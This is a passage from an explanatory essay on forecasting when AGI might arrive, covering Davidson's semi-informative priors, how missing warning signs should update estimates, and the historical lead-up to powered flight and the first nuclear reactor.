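| 1/2 | 1.5% | 1/66 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 1/164 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 1/364 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Nearly all of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from the shorter period, and little comes from the evidence of six more years of failure. For a new 16-year period, from 2027 to 2042, the best estimate is 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2%. Someone who compares an old forecast with a new one for the same date has to separate these two effects, or she will think she learned far more from the failures than she did.

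### What the years of failure are worth

The table also quantifies Karnofsky's point that a few decades of failure are weak evidence. Someone who began with a yearly estimate of 1/300 gave 64 straight failures an 82% chance, so seeing them lowers her estimate by only 18%, to 1/364. The drop is large only when the starting estimate is high, and at 1/1000 it is 6%.

Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who spends ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she had thought rain as likely as not each day, her estimated chance of rain the next day drops from 1/2 to 1/12, but if she had expected one wet day in fifty, it drops only from 1/50 to 1/60.

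Past failure is therefore better evidence against high probabilities than for very low ones. With one virtual success, no first-trial probability could give AGI more than a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. But failure alone can't justify a figure as low as 1%. Davidson concludes that anyone whose estimate is well below 5% must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be sensible, but it needs an argument other than seventy years of failure.

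The size of the revision also depends on the number of virtual successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 50 years fail. The estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. A high number is appropriate when a forecaster already knows how hard the task is, perhaps because many similar projects took about the same time. A very low number is appropriate when she expects the task to be either very easy or almost impossible, since a few failures would rule out the first possibility. Estimates from different reference classes for AGI vary widely, and Davidson settles on between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%, and the 8.9% to 6.4%.

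All of these calculations assume that success will come eventually. Arbital makes a related objection about sunrises, arguing that even in Laplace's day "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" deserved special weight because nature might well follow a strict rule. Similarly, AGI might be impossible to build. If a forecaster in 1956 gave that a 20% chance and put the other 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 would raise the 20% to 23%. Her chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 3.2%, compared with 4.2% if she had assumed that AGI was possible.

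In the same calculation, a more optimistic starting assumption can produce a lower forecast, because it makes so many failures very surprising unless AGI is impossible. If the forecaster had put the other 80% on Laplace's rule, by 2020 she would be about 94% sure that AGI is impossible, and her chance of seeing it by 2036 would be about 1%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 in place of Laplace's rule, that chance would be 6.3%. Davidson takes such large swings towards impossibility as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

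A forecaster who can't choose between first-trial probabilities can assign weights to several, provided she also updates the weights after each failure. Suppose she gave equal weight in 1956 to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After the failures up to 2020, the weights would be 7%, 36% and 56% respectively, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.4%. If she had kept the weights equal, that chance would be 9.5%, and her forecasts would be inconsistent with one another.

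### When the effort began, and what counts as a trial

The count of 64 failures depends on the starting date. The Dartmouth conference is a natural choice, but someone could argue for 2000, when by Davidson's estimate a very rich buyer could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. Earlier attempts might have been hopeless, in which case they would be weak evidence about attempts now. Someone could also argue for an earlier date, since philosophers were trying to reduce thought to symbols around 1650 and people have tried to save themselves work since society began.

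Counting from a later year raises the estimate because it includes fewer years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. With 1/300, the chance rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting every year since 5000 BC gives about 0.2% for any plausible first-trial probability, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate with 1/300 is about 3%.

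Davidson treats each year as a trial, but he also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, because a year of AI research should count for more if the field grows faster than most. He justifies using a percentage with a standard model of research, in which the level of technology A grows at the rate δLA^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. In this model, A is proportional to a fixed power of all the research done to date, so each 1% increase in that total multiplies A by the same factor, whether the field is young or old.

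American research overall grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson assumes 11% for AI, mainly because the number of AI papers had grown at about that rate for twenty years. At these rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half years of ordinary progress. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 160, the 16 years ahead count as 40, and the formula gives 40/499, or 8%. The added failures lower the chance per trial, but the added future trials more than offset this, so the forecast doubles.

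He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system. To relate these trials to calendar years, he assumes that one doubling of total research is equivalent to about five doublings of computing. The ratio comes from an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Starting from an annual chance of 1/300, he gets a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and about 13% if it costs $100 billion.

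Other versions of the computing model use biological estimates. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, roughly 10²⁴ operations. Another uses the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ operations. The evolutionary version implies a much harder task but gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, 22% against 16% on the generous spending assumption. This is because Davidson assumes in that version that no one could have succeeded before training runs reached about 10²¹ operations, which leaves hardly any failures to count. Averaging the computing models gives 15%.

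### The 2021 estimate and what has happened since

Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It gives an initial weight of 30% each to trials defined by years, by researchers and by computing, and 10% to AGI being impossible. His low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out trials defined by computing, and gives a 20% weight to AGI being impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, late starting dates and fast growth of inputs. For 2100, his central estimate is 20%, his low estimate 5% and his high estimate 35%. According to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, his central curve reaches 10% in about 2044.

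These figures are now out of date, partly because several of the years they cover have passed. When he also assumed that no one would build AGI by 2025, the 8% fell to 4.6%. The figures also rest on forecasts of inputs, and the computing forecast was too low. The largest system he knew of was OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and $4.6 million to train. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Computing had therefore grown by more than three factors of ten since GPT-3 in five years, while his central assumptions, spending of $1 billion and a hundredfold fall in the price of computing, allowed for a little over four factors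 of ten in sixteen years.

The forecast for growth in the number of researchers looks better. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or growth of 9% a year against the assumed 11%. But most of that decade had passed before the forecast, and publication counts exclude much of the work companies keep private.

When trials are measured by growth in computing, faster growth makes them happen sooner. In the version of the model that starts from 1/300 a year, the first-trial probability corresponds to an even chance of AGI within about 27 tenfold increases in computing. About 18 such increases occurred between 1956 and GPT-3, and 3 have occurred since, for a total of 21 without AGI. If growth could continue at the same pace, about 7 more would occur by the end of 2036. The chance of success in those 7 is 7/(27 + 21 + 7), or roughly 13%. The calendar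 version's estimate has meanwhile fallen to 2.6%. Both versions start from the same judgment about AGI in 1956, so the gap is entirely due to whether they count trials in years or in computing growth.

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses a different kind of model, which estimates how much computing AGI would need and how investment, hardware and better algorithms would supply it. On his central assumptions, AI can do all human cognitive work by about 2040, some three and a half years after it can do a fifth of that work. This is consistent with the 8%, which he had offered as a prior for someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI but not what it had achieved. He expected people to revise that prior with other evidence.

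### Objections to the trials

Laplace's rule treats research as a run of identical trials and lowers the estimated chance of success after every failure, which implies that AGI was never more likely than in 1957. One participant in the forum discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that technology improves, so the chance of success should rise with time.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and tests whether it matters. He builds versions in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In some, researchers can complete the steps in any order, and in others they must finish one before starting the next. The yearly chance of AGI begins near zero, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. He sets the inputs so that every version gives the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years, which is 25% for 1/300. A version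 with ten consecutive steps gives a higher chance than the simple model after about 50 years, and from then on the two differ by less than a factor of two. When researchers can complete the steps in any order, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two steps and to 6.9% with a hundred.

The estimates rise because the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s must be reassigned to other years, including the present. They also depend on not knowing how many steps remain, since after 64 years there may be only one. If a forecaster knew that three unrelated problems were still unsolved and applied Laplace's rule to each, her estimated chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%, although it would still be 22% by 2120.

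This is a good answer to the complaint about the shape of the curve, but it leaves open the larger question of whether the chance for the first century should stay at 25%. Keeping it there assumes that a many-step task is no harder than a one-step task. Someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred separate breakthroughs will probably doubt the 25% itself. Davidson accepts that she could then reach a very low estimate for 2036. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident of such a view, given how often scientific fields have succeeded, but he gives it some weight by raising the probability he assigns to AGI being impossible.

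The formula also works if research has no clear first trial, which was the objection of a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. If a trial is a month instead of a year, a first-trial probability of 1/3589 again gives an even chance of success within 299 years, and the estimate for 2036 is still 4.2%. A forecaster could drop the word "trial" and estimate the chance of success within the first fifty or hundred years, but that estimate would be no easier to defend than 1/300.

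Hindsight can lead a forecaster to count the same failures twice. Anyone choosing a first-trial probability today knows that the hopes of 1956 were not fulfilled, and that knowledge may lower the figure they choose before they apply the formula, which then lowers it again. Using reference classes such as mathematical conjectures or medicine reduces this risk somewhat, because their records don't depend on what happened in AI. But the forecaster could still choose or weight the classes with the outcome in mind.

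Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them before using the conclusion. Davidson's report carries the same risk, because readers who take only the 8% figure from it are also accepting a starting date, an exchange rate between research and computing, and weights that Davidson says he set by intuition. He published a calculator for readers who want to use their own values.

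Davidson also proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but he had not done so. The forum post *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice* applies this older rule to unsolved mathematical conjectures. Its author plans to count the solved ones after three, five and ten years, and to trust the rule less if the count falls outside a 99% interval. The post also suggests testing semi-informative priors similarly, by having experts use them to forecast events only a few years away.

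## How far a missing sign should move the estimate

Another year without AGI barely lowers the estimate, while a missing warning sign can lower it much more or not at all. The bakery example shows how to calculate how much a given missing sign should lower it.

Five of the ten shops that will close have cut their hours, and so have nine of the ninety that will stay open. That leaves 86 shops with their usual hours, and five of those will close. If the bakery has kept its usual hours, its chance of closing falls from 10% to 5 in 86, or 5.8%.

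The same count works for any sign. The detection probability, D, is the chance that the sign would be visible by now if the transition were due within the period. The false-alarm rate, F, is the chance that it would be visible by now although no transition is due. When the sign is missing, a share 1 − D of the cases with a transition remain possible, and a share 1 − F of the cases without one. The odds of a transition (the chance that it comes divided by the chance that it does not) therefore change as follows:

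new odds = old odds × (1 − D)/(1 − F).

For the bakery, the old odds are 1/9 and the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, so the new odds are 5/81, which is again a probability of 5.8%.

The table applies the rule to a prior of 10% and five invented signs. The last column uses D/F, the multiplier for a sign that has appeared.

| Sign | D | F | Odds multiplied by, if missing | 10% becomes, if missing | 10% becomes, if seen |
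|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always comes first | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 67% |
| Comes first half the time | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 5.5% | 53% |
| Seldom comes first | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 18% |
| Rare but almost never false | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 9.1% | 92% |
| Nearly always there anyway | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 11% |

Because F cannot be less than zero, the multiplier for a missing sign is never below 1 − D. To cut the odds tenfold, a forecaster therefore needs a sign that she would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing if the transition were coming. F matters less unless it is large, as in the last row. Excited press coverage of a new technology might fit that row, since it is common before real transitions and almost as common before disappointments. A complete lack of coverage would halve the odds, even though seeing it would barely change them.

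### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Cook (2011) complains in a blog post that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which many scientists would raise against all of this, confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct, although one could conceivably be alive somewhere. Such evidence can mislead. Biologists knew the coelacanth only from fossils and believed it had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

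*You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives two more cases. In one, a woman looks for her keys on a bookshelf and sees only books. In the other, an astrophysicist searches in vain for Vulcan, a planet that would have explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Both conclude that what they were looking for is not there. One look at the shelf is enough because keys there would be hard to miss. The Sun's glare could easily hide a small planet, so it took many failed searches to justify similar confidence about Vulcan.

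The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan using the law of likelihood, which holds that evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. His main example is an expedition that looks for fossils intermediate between two living species, to test whether they share an ancestor. Finding such a fossil is more probable if they do, so finding none is less probable if they do. Finding none is therefore at least some evidence against a common ancestor. In the terms used here, if D is greater than F, then 1 − D is less than 1 − F. This makes the slogan false as a general rule. Sober charitably takes it to mean that absence is often only very weak evidence, as it is when D is small.

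Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, accepts the proof but thinks the slogan contains a better point, which is that people can agree on what a discovery means while disagreeing about what a failed search means. Suppose the intermediate species certainly lived if there was a common ancestor, and had a 20% chance of living if there was not. Let q be the chance that, if the species lived, one of its members became a fossil and the expedition found it. A find then multiplies the odds of common ancestry by q/0.2q, which is 5 whatever q is. An empty dig multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − 0.2q), which is 0.99 if q is 1% and 0.12 if q is 90%. Estimating q requires judging how the animal lived, where its bones might have lasted and how well the expedition dug, and specialists will differ on all three.

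Secretive laboratories create the same difficulty in forecasting technology. Suppose a decisive result would exist by now with probability 0.8 if the transition were due and 0.1 if it were not. Suppose also that laboratories are equally likely to publish it in both cases. A published result multiplies the odds of a transition by eight, however rarely laboratories publish. If no result has appeared, a 10% estimate falls to 3.3% if laboratories publish nine such results in ten, but only to 9.4% if they publish one in ten.

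Strevens suggests that scientists may reasonably leave such disputed evidence out of science, because they need conclusions that everyone can check. A forecaster can't do the same, since she has to give a number. If she leaves her estimate unchanged, she in effect assumes that D equals F, which is usually harder to defend than a rough guess at either. When she can't choose between two values of D for a single sign, she can use their average, weighted by how plausible she finds each.

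The slogan does hold when nobody has searched, as when, in Strevens's example, the expedition's truck breaks down on the way to the site.

### An example with lead time

So far each sign has had one detection probability, but most signs become visible only some years before a transition. That interval, the lead time, makes a missing sign much stronger evidence against a transition soon than against one in later years.

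Suppose a forecaster gives a transition a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, or 10% in total. If the transition is coming in years 1 to 3, there is a 90% chance that the sign she is looking for is already visible. That chance is 50% if the transition is coming in years 4 to 6, 10% if it is coming in years 7 to 10, and 5% if it isn't coming within ten years. The table shows 1,000 equally likely futures.

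| Transition due in | Futures | With the sign | Without it | Chance before looking | Chance if the sign is missing | Chance if she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Years 4–6 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 3% | 1.7% | 16% |
| Years 7–10 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 4% | 4.0% | 4% |
| Not within ten years | 900 | 45 | 855 | 90% | 94% | 49% |
| All | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | | | |

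If the sign is missing, 909 futures remain, and 54 of them contain a transition within ten years, so her ten-year estimate falls from 10% to 5.9%. The short rule gives the same answer. In this case D is 0.46, because 46 of the 100 futures with a transition show the sign.

Nearly all of the fall comes from the early years. Her estimate for the first three years drops from 3% to 0.3%, while her estimate for years 7 to 10 hardly changes. If she also gave the transition a 1% chance in each of the forty years after year 10, her fifty-year estimate would fall only from 50% to 48%.

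A short lead time weakens the evidence even if the sign is very reliable. Suppose the sign has a 0.9 probability of appearing in the year before the transition, but before that year is no more likely to appear than if no transition were coming. Its absence then lowers the estimated chance of a transition within ten years only from 10% to 9.2%.

### Why expected evidence must balance

Before she looks, the forecaster has a 9.1% chance of seeing the sign and a 90.9% chance of not seeing it. If she sees it, her ten-year estimate will rise by about 41 points, to 51%. If she doesn't, it will fall by about 4 points, to 5.9%. Multiplied by their chances, the rise and the fall both come to 3.7 points, so the weighted average of the two estimates is the 10% she holds now.

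This must be true because looking for the sign only sorts the 100 futures with a transition into 46 that show it and 54 that do not. If her two possible estimates averaged 8%, she would already expect to end up at 8%, so her estimate today should be 8%. A closely related result, which Strevens calls the "risk principle", is that an experiment that might confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it.

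The possible changes to an estimate must balance on average, but they can differ in size. If a forecaster thinks a sign is unlikely to appear, she can consistently hold that its arrival would be decisive and that its absence means little. But if its arrival would raise her estimate, its absence must lower it at least slightly. And if she is almost certain the sign will still be missing next year, she should not plan on a large cut to her estimate then.

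A missing sign can even raise an estimate. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he inferred that the research had become secret. Open publication was less likely if the Americans were building a bomb, so its absence was evidence that they were. By the same reasoning, a steady flow of papers would have been evidence against a bomb. Suppose someone raises her estimate that AGI is near when laboratories publish AI results, and also raises it when they don't, because she thinks they are hiding something. She has either misjudged one of the two cases or set her estimate too low to begin with.

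### The hope function

People waiting for something that may never come can feel both that it must be about to happen and that it probably never will, and both feelings can be reasonable. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work this out for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if we imagine ten equally likely places, the eight drawers and two spots elsewhere. Each empty drawer removes one place but leaves the two spots elsewhere.

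| Drawers searched without success | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 80% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 1 | 7/9 = 78% | 1/9 = 11% |
| 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |

In general, if the desk has n drawers and the chance that it contains the letter starts at L, then after i empty drawers the chance that the letter is in the next one is L/(n − iL). This chance rises with each empty drawer because the denominator shrinks. The chance that the letter is anywhere in the desk is (n − i) times as large, and it falls with each empty drawer unless the searcher was certain at the start that the letter was there. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each time he breaks a bust and finds no pearl, he remains just as certain, and the chance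 that the pearl is in the next one rises. Similarly, if a forecaster is certain that a transition will come by 2050, no number of empty years before 2050 can lower that estimate.

Few people get this right unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 saw both that the overall chance falls and that the next chance rises, and nobody calculated either correctly. Two thirds of the answers kept one of the two chances fixed. Some students insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers were empty. In a later version the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and a third of a new group solved it. None of them could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. Forecasters would be wise to write out the futures, as in the table for lead time, instead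 of trusting their intuition about which way an estimate should move.

The shape of the prior determines whether a period without a transition raises the chance of one in the next period. Suppose someone in 1950 gave a transition an 80% chance of coming by 2030, spread evenly over the eight decades. By 1990, with no transition, her estimate of the chance by 2030 would have fallen to 67%, but her estimate for the next decade would have risen from 10% to 17%. In the formula Davidson uses for AGI, which has no such end point, each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next year. Davidson thinks a prior with an end point is appropriate only for someone with good grounds for choosing one. A bell-shaped prior also raises the next period's chance, but he rejects it for AGI because after 500 years of failure, each further year of failure would make a forecaster more confident of success.

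A missing sign is evidence mainly about the years just ahead, whereas a decade without the transition is no more informative about the next decade than about later ones. In the lead-time example, the missing sign lowers the chance of a transition next year from 1% to 0.1%. So the absence of a sign that usually comes three years ahead can easily outweigh the wait, even where the wait alone would be a reason to expect the transition sooner.

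### Ruling out the next few years

Estimating a detection probability for every year takes a lot of work, so many forecasters instead rule out a transition in the next few years. Davidson calls this the simplest way to add the state of the technology to a model that otherwise omits it. If AI systems at the end of 2020 were too far from AGI for anyone to build it by 2025, he could count those five years as failures in advance. Doing so lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

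These two figures imply that the model's prior probability was about 3.6% for the five years to 2025 and only 4.4% for the eleven years after them. The shortcut removes the 3.6% and rescales the rest. How much it lowers an estimate therefore depends on how much of the prior fell in the years ruled out, which in this case had more probability per year than the later ones.

In the lead-time example, ruling out the first three years gives a ten-year estimate of 7.2%, and ruling out the first six gives 4.3%. The full calculation gave 5.9%, which corresponds to ruling out a little over four years. The shortcut is therefore a fair approximation if the forecaster chooses the cut-off well, but that choice requires the same judgments as before. Davidson mentions how large the gap is between present systems and AGI, how fast they are improving, how steady the forecaster expects progress to be, and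 how sure she is of those judgments.

Its main weakness is that it sets the chance for the first three years to zero, when the full calculation left 0.3%. A 0.3% chance could rise if the sign appeared next month, but no evidence can raise a chance of zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. A 0.3% chance of disaster may also be enough to justify preparing for it. A forecaster who ruled out 2021 to 2025 in advance can't subtract those years again now that they have passed.

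### Forecasting the sign first

The other shortcut is to forecast when the sign will appear, then add the lead time. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) take only the first step. They forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI, but not when AGI will arrive. Their introduction describes this as predicting when AI "will start taxiing to the runway", not when it takes off. *New Paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of AI, quotes the passage.

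They model that waiting time with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, so the longer the wait has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. They justify this choice partly with a version of Laplace's rule, and Davidson points out that the distribution, like that rule, is too optimistic about the early years.

Davidson's example is a large settlement on Mars. He would not use his model to forecast the settlement directly, because there would presumably be clear signs long beforehand and there are none today. The model could still forecast when those signs will appear. Suppose building the settlement would take exactly 15 years and be visible throughout, construction has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and half of such projects succeed. With no construction under way, the chance of a settlement within 15 years is zero. For a settlement within 25 years, construction must start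 in the next ten, which has an 18% chance. Half of such projects succeed, so the chance of a settlement by then is 9%.

When the lead time is uncertain, the forecaster repeats the calculation for each possible length and weights the results by probability. If construction were equally likely to take 5 or 15 years, the chance of a settlement within ten years would be 2.4%, compared with zero for a fixed lead time of 15 years. The near-term risk therefore depends mostly on her shortest plausible lead time, not the average.

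This method suits Mars because nobody can found a city there unobserved. It works less well if a transition might arrive without the sign. In the lead-time example, a tenth of the transitions due within three years do so. The forecaster then has to estimate the chance of an unannounced arrival separately and add it. For AGI, people may also disagree about whether the sign has appeared.

### Several missing signs

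Sceptics seldom rely on one missing sign, and the 2025 forum post listed several. Multiplying the odds once for each missing sign can make the estimate badly wrong.

Suppose a forecaster is watching for five signs, each with a detection probability of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. One missing sign lowers a 10% estimate to 5.5%. If all five are missing and she applies the rule five times, her estimate falls to 0.4%. That is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once she knows whether a transition is due, the absence of one doesn't change the probability of seeing the others.

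Now suppose the 0.5 is an average of two equally likely possibilities. If the transition will be gradual, weaker versions of it will be visible beforehand, and each sign appears with probability 0.95. If it will be abrupt, each sign appears with probability 0.05, the same as the false alarm rate. The first missing sign still lowers the estimate to 5.5%. But it also makes it very likely that any coming transition would be abrupt, and the other signs would usually be missing before an abrupt transition anyway. The second missing sign therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 instead of 0.53. After all five, the estimate is 5.3%, more than ten times the figure from multiplying the odds by 0.53 five times, and a hundred more missing signs of this sort would not lower it further.

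Signs can also overlap because they rest on the same measurements. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so reports of flat productivity and flat growth use much the same data. Checking one sign repeatedly is the extreme case. If the forecaster in the lead-time example looked every month for a year, found nothing, and multiplied the odds again each time, her 10% would fall to about 1 in 8,000, although she would have learned hardly anything from the twelfth look that she hadn't learned from the first.

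Davidson also assumed independence when he calculated a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036 with three problems unsolved. He notes that the result would be the same if researchers had already solved 997 of a thousand problems. Under independence, those successes are no reason to think the last three are easier, though few people would reason that way about a real project.

The remedy is to take the signs one at a time and ask how likely each would be to be missing if the transition were still due, given that the earlier ones are missing. For a second measure of the same economy, the answer is probably close to 1, so the estimate should barely move. A missing sign from a different field deserves more weight, because it would show up even if the economic statistics lagged by years.

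## How often past transitions gave warning

Every detection probability so far has been invented. To get real ones, a forecaster has to look at technologies that did arrive and ask who could have seen which signs, and how many years ahead. In his 2017 essay on the missing fire alarm, Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that such technologies give little warning, using powered flight and nuclear energy as his main examples. Neither changed society as much as industrialisation did, but both left good records of what people knew beforehand.

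### The Wright brothers

Yudkowsky writes that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told Orville that flight was fifty years away. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes Wilbur admitting this and adding that he had distrusted himself ever since. But he was recalling the remark in a 1908 speech, and he had made it after a bad summer of glider trials, when the wings produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. It wasn't his settled opinion. In May 1900 he had begun his first letter to Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with flight experimenters, by saying he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

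Octave Chanute's introduction to Wilbur Wright's September 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), comes close to a list of warning signs. Chanute reported that steam engines now weighed only 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines 12½ to 15, which he said gave "some hope" that people would eventually fly, at least for limited purposes. He considered stability the important problem still to solve. Other signs were older. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in the 1890s, and in 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre.

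The brothers dealt with stability in 1902, when they built a glider they could steer. According to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *The French Connection*, Chanute told the Aero-Club de France about the gliders on 2 April 1903, eight months before the first powered flight. People outside this circle concluded from what they saw that powered flight was far off. After Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac that October, ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the New York Times guessed that a working one might take one million to ten million years.

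News of the flight also travelled slowly. French specialists had the details by March 1904. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute passes on a French experimenter's report of a 59-second flight over 266 metres. Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* accepted in 1906, more than two years after the flight, that the brothers had solved the problem. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* describes them as still unknown to press and public in October 1905, when their machine could stay up for half an hour. They first flew in public in 1908. Someone who relied on newspapers could have reported "no sign of powered flight" for years after it existed.

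### Nuclear energy

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Yudkowsky compares him to AI engineers who judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with this year's tools. But Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that Rutherford stressed that his claim applied only to the means and knowledge of the time, and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among those who agreed. With that qualification he was right, because nobody in 1933 knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain itself.

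Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. If a neutron could split an atom and release more than one new neutron, those could split further atoms, and so on. Szilard patented the idea and tried to find an element that would behave this way. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls giving up and writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, in a letter dated 21 December 1938. That same week, chemists in Berlin wrote up their discovery that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled his letter by telegram on the 26th.

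Szilard probably wanted to see this sign more than anyone else in the world, and he stopped looking in the week it appeared. A reactor was then four years away. Forecasters in 1937 or early 1938 could not have found the decisive sign by paying more attention, because it did not yet exist.

This changed in January 1939. A physicist who talked to Szilard in Washington that month recalls, in an interview for the oral-history archive Web of Stories, that the only unanswered question was whether a splitting uranium atom releases extra neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, through a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to keep the matter secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

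Yudkowsky describes this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but Fermi was guessing the result of a measurement that no one had yet made, and events with a 10% chance do happen. Szilard soon made the measurement. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's own experiment soon showed them too, and a French group published the same finding in Nature on 18 March. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he says he has lost the citation, so this deserves little weight.

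The table sets the two cases side by side.

| Time before the event | Powered flight (December 1903) | First reactor (December 1942) |
|---|---|---|
| About nine or ten years | Lilienthal was making his glides | Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but no element to try it with |
| Five years | Langley's unmanned model had flown | Szilard's search was failing |
| Two to four years | Engines had become light enough, and Wilbur Wright said "fifty years" | Journals had reported fission and the extra neutrons, soon after Fermi said "10%" |
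| Under a year | The Wrights had a glider they could steer, and Chanute had described their work in Paris | The insiders knew, and the work was secret |
| When the public found out | 1908 | August 1945 |

### Signs that did not exist and signs that experts misread

These cases involve two different failures. In 1937 there was no sign of a reactor to find, so the lack of signs was no evidence against one being built within five years. In 1901 there were several good signs of flight, but Wilbur Wright misjudged how much was left to do, even though he knew those signs better than almost anyone. A forecaster who ignored his pessimism and kept a list of milestones, such as unmanned powered flight, light engines and steerable gliders, could have seen that fewer remained. So the detection probability depends on which sign a forecaster looks for. Before the first flight, it was high for technical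 steps but low for a leading expert saying that flight was near.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that not seeing how to do something feels the same at almost any distance from success, so a forecaster learns little from an expert's estimate of "fifty years". He adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, so what everyone else knows is weak evidence about it. But he allows some foresight shortly before a breakthrough. Three months before the reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was far off, because he could see how to build the reactor.

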